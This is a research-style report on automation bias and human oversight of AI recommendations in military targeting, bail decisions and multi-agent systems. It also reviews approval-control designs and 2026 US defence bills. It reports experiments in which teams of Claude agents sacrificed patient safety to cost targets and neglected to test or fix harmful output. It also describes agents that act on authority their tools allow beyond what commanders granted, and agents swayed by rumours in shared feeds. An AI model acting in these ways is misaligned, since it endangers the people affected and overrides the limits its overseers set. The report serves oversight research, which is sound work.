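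The cadets' lower rate of wrong switches seems a more reliable finding, but its cause is unclear. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, which may have helped. Cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. The gap in wrong switches remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not adjust for all the other differences between volunteers at an American military academy and young people tested in nine countries three years earlier. They acknowledge that they cannot show that training caused the lower rate.

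### Does knowing about AI reduce reliance on it?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested a public sample of 9,000 adults in countries including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. The study combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with moderate scores and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

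Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If this explanation is right, a short introductory course on AI could make officers rely on it more, and only a longer one would make them rely on it less.

The curve gives only limited support for that conclusion, because few respondents were near the top of the index and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. In the later study, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice once the researchers had separated cadets from the public. The curve also shows how often people changed their answers, which they should do when the advice is correct.

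### Agreement, accuracy and detection

Experiments can separately measure how often people agree with the machine, how often they are right, and how often they catch its errors. Suppose three officers review all 100 of a system's outputs, 90 of which are correct.

| Officer | Outputs rejected | Agreement with the machine | Correct decisions | Machine errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 100% | 90% | 0 of 10 |
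| B | 5 wrong, 10 right | 85% | 85% | 5 of 10 |
| C | 8 wrong, 2 right | 90% | 96% | 8 of 10 |

Officer A checks nothing yet makes more correct decisions than B. But if each output is a proposed strike, A approves ten wrong strikes and B approves five. An army that measured only agreement would prefer A, and one concerned only with automation bias might prefer B because B disagrees with the machine most often. C is better than both, but the agreement rate doesn't show that.

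Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured changes towards the adviser's answer, which is closest to measuring agreement. The figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are closer to measuring detection, because they show how often people accepted a wrong answer they could have checked.

### Simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people did far worse. The first tested 135 students and the second 423 people online. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

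When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Across all cases of disagreement, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the robot agreed, participants became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

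Switching may have been reasonable. Suppose a participant who is right 65 per cent of the time believes the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the robot would be right about 68 per cent of the time, so it makes sense to switch. The participants were wrong to think the robot was competent, but they had no way to find out, because the symbol had disappeared and nobody told them which answers had been correct.

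That probably explains much of the difference from the aircraft study, where the evidence was still available. An approver who sees only a name and a score is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants, while one who can open the intelligence file has a better chance of catching a mistake.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real targeting. They told participants that errors would mean killing children, but nobody was in danger. Participants were somewhat less willing to change their answer when they had first identified civilians, so wrong advice to kill may be a little less persuasive than wrong advice to hold fire.

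### The Dane County bail trial

Evidence from courts is more realistic. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judicial decisions. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age, criminal history and the current charge to estimate whether an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying.

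*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that, for the randomisation, court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the commissioner, a judicial officer, only if the case number ended in an even digit.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Commissioners who saw the scores moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58 per cent when the commissioner did not. But 28 per cent of people whose scores were shown committed a new crime, against 27 per cent of the others, and the two groups did not differ significantly on this measure or on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

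Griffin and colleagues' best guess is that the scores distinguished poorly between high and low risks, and that bail affected the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of people. If they are right about bail, even a perfect score could not have improved these outcomes much.

Measuring whether commissioners made fewer mistakes is harder, because nobody knows how a person who received cash bail would have behaved without it. But the groups can still be compared because, with randomisation, both should contain about the same number of people who would have behaved well without cash bail. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without scores, commissioners release 620 people on signature bonds who then stay out of trouble; with scores, they release 600. Commissioners who saw the scores must then have imposed unnecessary cash bail on about 20 more people.

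Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this reasoning to interim data from the trial. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not change the error rate. Decision-makers still departed from about a quarter of the recommendations they saw, but according to the paper's 2024 version, which covers 1,891 cases, they did not reliably override the wrong ones.

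Following the score every time would have been worse, because it recommended cash bail for more people who did not need it. So did Llama 3, a language model that the researchers gave the same information. (Llama 3 dates from 2024, and its result says little about how today's much stronger models would do.)

Following machine recommendations more often can also improve decisions. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) concluded in a RAND study, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, that if judges who seldom follow such recommendations did so more often, courts could release more people and reduce racial disparities without harming public safety. In Dane County the recommendations were generally harsher than the human decisions, so following them would have reduced releases.

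### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies ask.

His second objection follows from the first. If the oversight does not work but the law treats it as a safeguard, the requirement makes it easier to adopt a bad system. An agency can answer concerns about errors by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official, who may have had neither the time nor the information to catch the mistake.

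Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

The Dane County results support part of Green's argument. The people deciding did better than the score would have done alone, so keeping them was worthwhile. But they did about as well without the score, so a county that had to show beforehand that the score improved decisions would have struggled to do so. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong if it means that they never catch errors, since the cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they received. The claim is much better supported if it means that an agency should not assume its staff will catch errors until it has tested them.

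His proposal to demand proof at the start could also keep out a system that would have become useful, because some oversight works only after an agency has used a system for a while and learned how it fails. An agency could reasonably get the evidence from a limited trial in which the output does not yet affect anyone.

### Training, first judgments and displayed uncertainty

One reply to Green is that agencies could improve oversight. The cadets' results suggest that training may help, but they are weak evidence for any particular course because cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. Practice with feedback on a system's real mistakes would probably do this better than general lessons about AI.

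Asking approvers to reach their own view before they see the machine's has more direct support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, and Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing a period of deliberation before the advice arrives. Yet their participants had already answered and rated their confidence, and most still switched when the robot disagreed. They might have followed it even more often without answering first, but a first judgment clearly does not protect people who cannot go back to the evidence. A first judgment does put any change of mind on record, as a judge's provisional sentence would.

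Displaying uncertainty has mixed results. Holbrook's robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but most of them followed it anyway. In the aircraft study, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference in the matched public sample.

Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, which it would be if the description of the adviser were true. But in the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were trusting a claim they could not check. A supplier who exaggerated its test results could mislead careful officers more than careless ones.

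A warning about a particular output, such as "rear of vehicle obscured", should be more useful than a general one because it tells the approver what to look at. According to *Trusting the Tool*, longer explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For a target nomination, a link to last week's satellite image would probably help more than a paragraph on why the software chose the building.

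### Planting errors to test reviewers

An agency could also insert outputs it knows are wrong and see whether reviewers catch them. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Testing approvers with planted errors matters more as systems improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a system is wrong once in 200 outputs, an analyst who reviews 40 a day will meet a real error about once a week, and the agency may never find out whether the analyst noticed it. If the agency plants one error a day, it can test each analyst about 20 times a month. An analyst who catches 12 of the 20 has a catch rate of 60 per cent, give or take 21 points. Pooling the results of ten analysts with the same combined rate would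 narrow the margin to about 7 points.

None of these experiments tested planted errors directly. Planting too many errors could do harm, because people who see frequent false alarms may stop using a good system. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or analysts will learn to spot the tests. Engineers must make sure that a fictitious target can never reach a weapon, even if everyone approves it. Courts could not ethically plant false scores in real cases, but judges could review mock files.

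### Time pressure and language-model advisers

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue with help from an AI, sometimes under time pressure. Across 560 assessments, the AI's advice led them to correct a mistaken judgment in 29 cases and abandon a correct one in 38 (about 7 per cent). Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned correct judgments. It may have made the resulting errors larger, but too little data remained to test this formally.

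Language models can also write a persuasive case for a wrong answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that their fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people who had fluent help felt they understood a lot but learned the least. An officer who reads a well-argued paragraph about a target might likewise feel they had checked it. Neither paper tested officers or judges, and the advisers in the aircraft and drone experiments gave an identification without a real argument for it.

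### From experiments to combat and courts

Studies of the general public may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. All four studies without evidence of bias tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did realistic work and still showed the bias.

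Other differences suggest that the experiments overstate how well people catch errors in practice. The experiments' advisers were wrong about half the time, whereas a system in service should be wrong less often, which gives people more reason to stop checking. Participants handled ten or twelve cases, not dozens a day for months. One Israeli officer recalled being shouted at by a superior for more targets, and participants faced no such pressure.

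A test of individual judgment also cannot detect a policy of deferring to the machine. A cadet who would reject bad advice in a survey might still approve it under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures call for soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers' decisions. The officers who described Lavender alleged something close to this.

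For courts, the Dane County trial is better evidence than any simulation because commissioners were deciding about real people. But it covers only one county, one fairly weak score and bail decisions, not prison sentences. An army could run a comparable trial by randomly choosing which analysts see the software's recommendations during exercises, where the organisers know which targets are genuine. If it also varied the time allowed and had commanders press for more targets in some sessions, it could measure how many errors its approvers catch under those conditions.

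## Chains of AI agents: keeping approval separate from advice

Participants in most of those experiments had one adviser and could tell its answer from their own. An approver who works with AI agents may see only the final output of several programs that passed work to one another. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) proposes such a system for the Brazilian armed forces. A coordinating agent splits an officer's request into subtasks and delegates them to specialist agents, each with access to only part of the data. A person must approve any recommendation that would affect a weapon before it takes effect. But that person depends on what the agents pass on, and some errors arise only when agents work in a chain.

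### From recommendation to instruction

An officer who reads "move the screening unit north" in a staff paper knows from the setting whether it is a proposal or an order. When one language model sends that sentence to another, it arrives as text in the same form as a commander's instruction. The receiving agent may carry it out if it has a tool to do so.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a system that proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other reassigns the unit protecting the main force an hour before the main force goes into action, leaving the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable. A tester who counts both as "unit reassignments" and checks only one could miss the dangerous change. The paper warns that such a system uses whatever authority its tools allow, whether or not a commander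 has explicitly authorised it. If the system's account can issue orders, a prompt instruction only to advise is weak protection.

Agents can also produce a plan that none of them has assessed as a whole. Suppose one agent estimates that a strike on an office building will kill nobody, assuming it happens at night. Another agent, which assigns aircraft, finds a drone free at 10 a.m. and moves the strike to that time. A third writes a summary with the new time and the old casualty estimate. Each agent did its task correctly, yet the approver reads that a strike on a full office will kill nobody.

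### Three agents and one outdated database

Suppose an army's database lists a building as a barracks, although a charity took it over years ago. One agent nominates the building from the database, a second describes it from the same entry, and a third checks the description against "official records", which consist of that entry. The approver sees three agents in agreement, although all of them relied on one outdated entry.

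Suppose a source of this kind is right 80 per cent of the time, and the building had an even chance of being a barracks before anyone looked. One source reporting a barracks makes the odds 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Three independent sources that agreed would make the odds 64 to 1, or about 98.5 per cent. But these agents all rely on the same source, so their agreement leaves the odds at 4 to 1. Across 65 such buildings, an approver who treated the agents as independent sources would expect about one mistake, when the average would be 13.

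*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that any number of perfectly correlated votes count as one. If nine independent and equally accurate analysts split five to four, four votes on each side cancel out, leaving one vote and odds of 4 to 1 again. The divided analysts provide as much evidence as the three unanimous agents, and their disagreement at least warns the approver of doubt.

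Running each agent on a different model only partly prevents shared errors. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), notes that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. And when an entry is outdated, as at Minab, no model can detect from it that a building's use has changed.

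Adding a vote or a reviewer may not stop agents from accepting rumours. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested agents that read a shared feed. They accepted a rumour more than half the time under majority voting, and also when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the conclusion. The paper suggests recording which pieces of evidence support each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself.

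With such a record, the approver's screen could show "3 agents, 1 source, last checked 2016" instead of three confirmations. If somebody later corrected the entry, staff could find every nomination based on it.

### The *Aligning AI Teams* experiments

A group of agents can do worse than one for reasons other than shared data. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the two software tasks, each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each programmer.

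One task was to build a program that decides whether to treat hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. These goals conflicted because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 per cent target, would bring the average to $1,080 before any other costs. The finished program therefore showed which goal the agents had sacrificed.

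Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points with the two least capable models.

In the other software task, agents built a program that recommends news articles and had to weigh misinformation against the number of views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten scenarios, some of them ethically fraught. They found a clear gap with Opus 4.1, some gaps with Opus 4.7 and smaller ones with the rest. An army that had tested a model as a single agent could not use that result to predict how a team of agents would behave,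 and a team's good result on one task would not show that it would do well on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice the patients it missed, or to try to fix it. They tended to stick to their own part of the work even when they saw harm. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but after the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

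This evidence is good but not conclusive. Another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from the transcripts, and it had been given each run's result beforehand. It had to support its judgments with quotations, but it may still have looked harder for neglect in the bad runs. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file, and to write a document setting out the safety requirements. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents. In the news task, it brought them within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither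 did group chats or mutual review, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

These experiments did not involve weapons or arrests, but a chain that prepares target nominations divides the work in a similar way. One agent could sensibly check the complete nomination, including whether the casualty estimate still fits the planned time. But its powers should be narrower than the safety lead's. It should be able to stop a nomination or send it back, but not approve one, because that would give an AI agent the authority the army meant to keep for a commander.

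### Four properties of a system that only advises

Several papers from 2026 propose ways to build that limit into software. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, are mainly worried about suppliers. If an army depends on a company's model, the company can influence military decisions by restricting, updating or withdrawing it. They use "decision sovereignty" for a state's ability to keep control of such matters as policy, model versions, audit records and final approval. In their view, having a person somewhere in the process does not secure this. They call for four properties:

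- contestability: authorised staff can reject an output without breaking the workflow
- traceability: staff can see which model, version, data and rules shaped the output
- escalation: ambiguous or high-consequence cases automatically go to more senior reviewers
- non-self-execution: an output cannot directly trigger force or coercion.

Non-self-execution is the most important of these for keeping advice separate from permission. Wei and Shu propose that models produce structured information rather than commands, with a separate authorisation layer between the two. Contestability is harder to preserve in longer chains. If six agents have already built a plan around a nomination, rejecting it means redoing their work, which gives a hurried officer a reason to accept the nomination.

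Escalation is least dependable in a chain if it relies on software to detect ambiguity, because three matching outputs do not look ambiguous even when they all come from one database. A rule based on consequences would be safer, such as sending every proposed strike in a town to a senior officer. Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual and report no tests.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

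*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). An organisation would register each AI agent and link it to an identified person or body responsible for it. It would then write the agent's authority into signed documents that both people and software can read. For a military system, these would include the rules of engagement and the mission plan.

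A component called a legal interlock, which the agent cannot overrule, checks each act the agent proposes against those documents. The interlock can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a person, or forward the question to the central system that holds the agent's legal record.

AULA also controls how authority passes between agents. An agent can delegate only authority it has, and each delegation can only narrow that authority. A coordinating agent with permission only to request photographs could not create another agent with permission to assign a missile. If a commander withdraws the coordinator's authority, every agent below it also loses its authority once the withdrawal reaches the systems that check permissions.

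The most serious acts would require clearance through several interlocks. Blycha and colleagues compare this with a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander had to match his half with the ruler's before he could mobilise fifty or more armoured troops, except in an emergency signalled by beacon fire. In a modern force, certain attacks might require clearance through both a commander's interlock and a legal officer's.

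Unlike the tally, an interlock is software, and it usually allows an act because the act fits clauses that someone approved earlier. Blycha and colleagues call this "judgment written in advance", but the approval is general. Unless the clauses require escalation, a commander's interlock and a lawyer's interlock could both allow a strike that neither officer has seen.

The design allows armed forces to avoid this by writing the clauses so that every attack on a person or building goes to both officers. Blycha and colleagues say that judgments of distinction and proportionality remain with the commander and the legal officer.

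### One approval, step by step

An approval control can be much simpler than AULA. Suppose AI agents have prepared a file on a warehouse, and a colonel has the authority to approve a strike.

1. The colonel reads the file and signs a consent for one act: this warehouse, with this weapon, between 14:00 and 15:00. The consent also identifies the version of the file she read, version 7.
2. The agents pass the consent to the system that would carry out the strike. They cannot alter it, because her digital signature stops matching if anyone changes even one digit of the coordinates.
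3. That system checks the signature, her authority, the target, the weapon and the time. It also checks that nobody has cancelled the consent or used it before.
4. At 14:20 an analyst records that displaced families have moved into the warehouse. The file is now version 8, so the consent for version 7 is no longer valid.
5. The system does nothing and notifies the colonel. It would also do nothing if the consent were missing or it could not complete a check.

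Published designs already include most of these parts. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a person signs a mandate that lists what an agent may do, which acts need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, and when the mandate expires. Each request separately records whether the act falls within the mandate and whether a person approved that specific act. An investigator could therefore distinguish general approval from authorisation of a specific act.

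*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) adds an audit rule that requires the checking component to log each act before passing it on, and to reject the act if logging fails. The component also does not act if its information about cancelled approvals is too old.

In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and tested EffectMatch, a system for business software. In their example, an application approves an invoice payment, but the company then blocks the supplier. This cancels the approval, even though the payment request hasn't changed. EffectMatch also holds back database changes until it has compared them with what the application approved. In tests on 206 tasks, it let every correct operation through and stopped every incorrect one.

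That comparison could be very useful to a benefits agency. If an official approved a correction to someone's record and the software also created a penalty, the system could cancel both changes before a letter went out. Nobody can hold back a missile's effects for inspection, so only checks before launch help with strikes.

### What a valid signature leaves open

This control prevents an agent from turning a recommendation into an order, switching the target or reusing expired consent. Consent limited to one hour would have expired well before the Israeli air force bombed a house in Gaza based on a seven-hour-old alert.

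But the colonel's signature looks the same whether she studied the file for an hour or glanced at it for 20 seconds. It proves only that the order is genuine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a signed token proves that a key delegated authority, not that a person intended the particular effect. More cryptography would not prove intent either. Blycha and colleagues concede that AULA would record a careless approval under the approver's name but would not prevent it. An audit record of which documents the colonel opened, and for how long, would give an investigator more evidence, though it could not prove that she had thought about them.

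Cancellation works only if new evidence reaches the file. The analyst's note about the school in Minab was in a separate tool, so it would not have cancelled the consent. An error already in the file when the colonel signed would not cancel it either, because the file would not have changed. The control should therefore also require recent evidence, such as a photograph of the building from the past week, before it accepts a consent.

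Someone also has to decide which changes cancel a consent. If a corrected spelling does, the colonel will have to sign again and again, and she may stop reading what she signs. If only a change of coordinates does, the strike could go ahead after the families arrive. A reasonable rule would cover at least changes to the building's location, its use and the people thought to be inside.

A withdrawal of consent also takes time to reach the strike system. If the system accepts information up to five minutes old, it could act on consent the colonel withdrew four minutes earlier. A ten-second limit would nearly remove that risk, but it would block many lawful strikes when communications are poor. The resulting delay is usually acceptable when the target is a warehouse, but not when a ship is defending itself against missiles.

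None of this helps if an agent can reach the weapon by another route. EffectMatch does not start an operation until it has confirmed that it can observe or block every route by which the operation could have a lasting effect. A military version would need the same rule, and engineers would have to repeat the check whenever they connected a new system.

### From proposals to working systems

Simpler approval controls already exist in commerce. Blycha and colleagues describe the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a customer signs a mandate that an AI agent presents to payment services as proof of what the customer wanted. Salesforce has connected its messaging service Slack to agent-control software so staff can approve or reject an agent's request for more permissions. Blycha and colleagues object that the approval message is stored apart from the permission it changed. If someone edits or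 deletes the message, the record of what staff approved may no longer match what the agent could do.

There is also some evidence that rules work when developers put them outside the model. Blycha and colleagues cite a trial at Flinders University in Australia that placed a layer of fixed rules between users and four leading models. The layer controlled which sources a model could rely on, required citations, and declined high-risk questions or sent them to a person. It improved every model's results across about 12,600 scored answers. The researchers recommend it only for single questions and answers, not for agents that act.

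The military designs have much less evidence to support them. The Brazilian architecture is a proposal, and Wei and Shu offer a framework without an experiment. An instance of AULA is running in simulations on a supercomputer, but Blycha and colleagues have not yet published the results. They also say that their claims that the system prevents certain failures still need a formal specification and an explicit account of the attacks it must withstand.

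An army could test the simpler control in an exercise without waiting for any of this. Officers would sign consents for mock strikes. The organisers would then change the evidence behind some consents, tamper with others and cut the communications link at random. They could count how many invalid strikes the system let through and how many valid ones it blocked.

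## Rules for military decision support: the US proposals of 2026 and international texts

No US law requires the armed forces to adopt approval controls like AULA for AI that recommends targets. The Pentagon's main policy on human judgment over force covers weapons, and a system such as Maven is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. In 2026 members of Congress tried to fill part of this gap through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy for the US armed forces.

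### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from 2012, and the department last revised it in 2023. It requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in a way that leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force to the people who command and operate them. The department must also test these weapons under realistic conditions and train the people who use them. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Some are exempt from this approval, including supervised defences against sudden missile attacks.

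The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find possible targets and point them out to the operator, and it does not need the senior review. For example, a missile launcher with a recognition program that highlights a vehicle for its crew falls under the directive as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the same program highlights the vehicle for an analyst at headquarters, and an aircraft attacks the vehicle six hours later, the program has had the same influence on the choice of target. But it is arguably not part of any weapon system, so the directive's requirements may not apply to it.

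In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the Pentagon's definitions over replacing them. An update would do little for decision support unless it also covered software that does not fire weapons.

### The Senate draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that section 1647 covers both autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, so it would apply to Maven. The Pentagon would have to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Under the draft's definition, they must be able to oversee the system while it uses force, and to step in or terminate the attack.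 They must also be able to ensure compliance with the law and understand the context in which the system operates.

The first part of that definition suits a weapon much better than an advisory system. Maven doesn't use force, so a planner has nothing to terminate. A planner who doubts a nomination needs to see the evidence and be free to reject the nomination. Even for weapons, the wording seems to allow a system that fires unless somebody stops it, which is how Patriot's automatic mode worked in 2003.

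The draft's practical requirements are more useful. The Pentagon would review each system's design for human oversight and for the risk to "nontargets", then review the system again before fielding it and update the legal review. It would sort systems into two tiers by risk, each with its own required level of human judgment. It would test them in realistic conditions and keep a repository of incidents in which they failed. Separately, the bill requires training in how to question or override a system's outputs and how to disengage the system.

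The simulated drone strikes suggest that such training would help little if the analyst's screen showed only a name and a score. The repository could also miss cases like Minab, where Maven apparently handled an outdated entry as its makers intended. An official could reasonably conclude that the software had not failed and record nothing.

Section 1653 requires the defence secretary to issue regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command. No autonomous or AI-enabled weapon system may remove human responsibility for its use. The section assigns responsibility for a strike but does not require anyone to check the target.

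The Senate draft would also ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to carry out certain kinds of surveillance in the United States, or to apply lethal force through autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects these bans to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

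### The House draft

The House provisions are looser but cover more of decision support. Section 1502 would set up a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI systems. Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to cover AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force. The updated directive would need rules on human responsibility, audit records, testing, training and human intervention, and categories showing which uses are allowed for which systems. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, was behind both sections.

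This is the clearest attempt in either bill to bring advice under the same policy as weapons, but its wording leaves two gaps. A system must be "intended" to influence decisions on force, and a general-purpose language model or mapping program might not be, even if targeting staff use it every day. The influence must also be "material", and the House wording has no test for that. In the SCHUFA case, the European court could look at how often banks refused people with low scores. The Pentagon could similarly measure how often staff drop a target that the software has ranked highly.

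Section 1524 also leaves the Pentagon to write the rules. A directive binds the department, but a later secretary can rewrite it without Congress's approval. The Senate's requirements would be harder to undo because they would be in a statute.

### The separate bills

Many of the Senate draft's ideas come from bills that senators introduced in the months before. Section 1647 draws on the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, including its reviews and tiers of human judgment. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" is in Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), which defines it similarly.

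The three bans match those in Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, which her office summarises in *AI GUARDRAILS Act* (2026). Her bill would let the defence secretary waive the ban on autonomous lethal force in extraordinary circumstances, provided the system's error rate was no higher than a trained person's. The Senate draft has no such waiver.

Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) deals more directly with advice. It covers systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". But the system must still be an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, so the recognition program at headquarters might again not be covered. The bill requires a named commander to be accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements", which would permit a single general approval for a thousand strikes.

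Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review. This is sensible, but the Minab entry would not have triggered a review because the output did not look uncertain. A sixth bill, by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to study whether working with AI erodes people's skills. If it does, an analyst who can override the software today may be less able to do so in five years.

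### The compromise text in December 2026

By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's was still the committee version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators then worked on a compromise, and on 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the final text, the 4,110-page *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to consider it the next day. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded.

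The text was therefore not yet law, and negotiators could still drop or rewrite any section of the House or Senate draft when they agreed a compromise. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since 1961, so some version will very probably become law. The previous year's act already has some relevant provisions. LawAI, a legal research institute, says these include a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons.

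### How much time and what evidence

None of the Senate bills specifies how much time a person should get to review a recommendation. Just Security asks whether operators can exercise independent judgment when they must validate hundreds of recommendations under time pressure. An officer given 20 seconds to review a target could still meet the Senate definition of "ultimate human responsibility" if he could refuse the target, understood the general situation and had attended the training course.

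A fixed minimum review time would be a poor remedy, because an analyst can leave a file open for an hour without reading it, and soldiers under fire can't wait an hour. A better rule would make commanders plan the number of targets around the number of reviewers. If checking a building properly takes an hour, 50 analysts working ten hours a day can check 500 buildings a day. A commander could still set a pace of 1,000 targets a day, but would need 100 analysts or have to start checking earlier.

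In July, House members Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs addressed the quality of evidence in a separate bill. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI, except in missile defence.

Of these proposals, only this one clearly demands a second source, but it requires that source to be free of AI when it should require independence. In the Minab school case, a planner could have complied by checking Maven's recommendation against the same outdated database entry, because the database is not AI. A new satellite image analysed by a computer-vision program might not count.

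### AI in the early stages, and the pace of strikes

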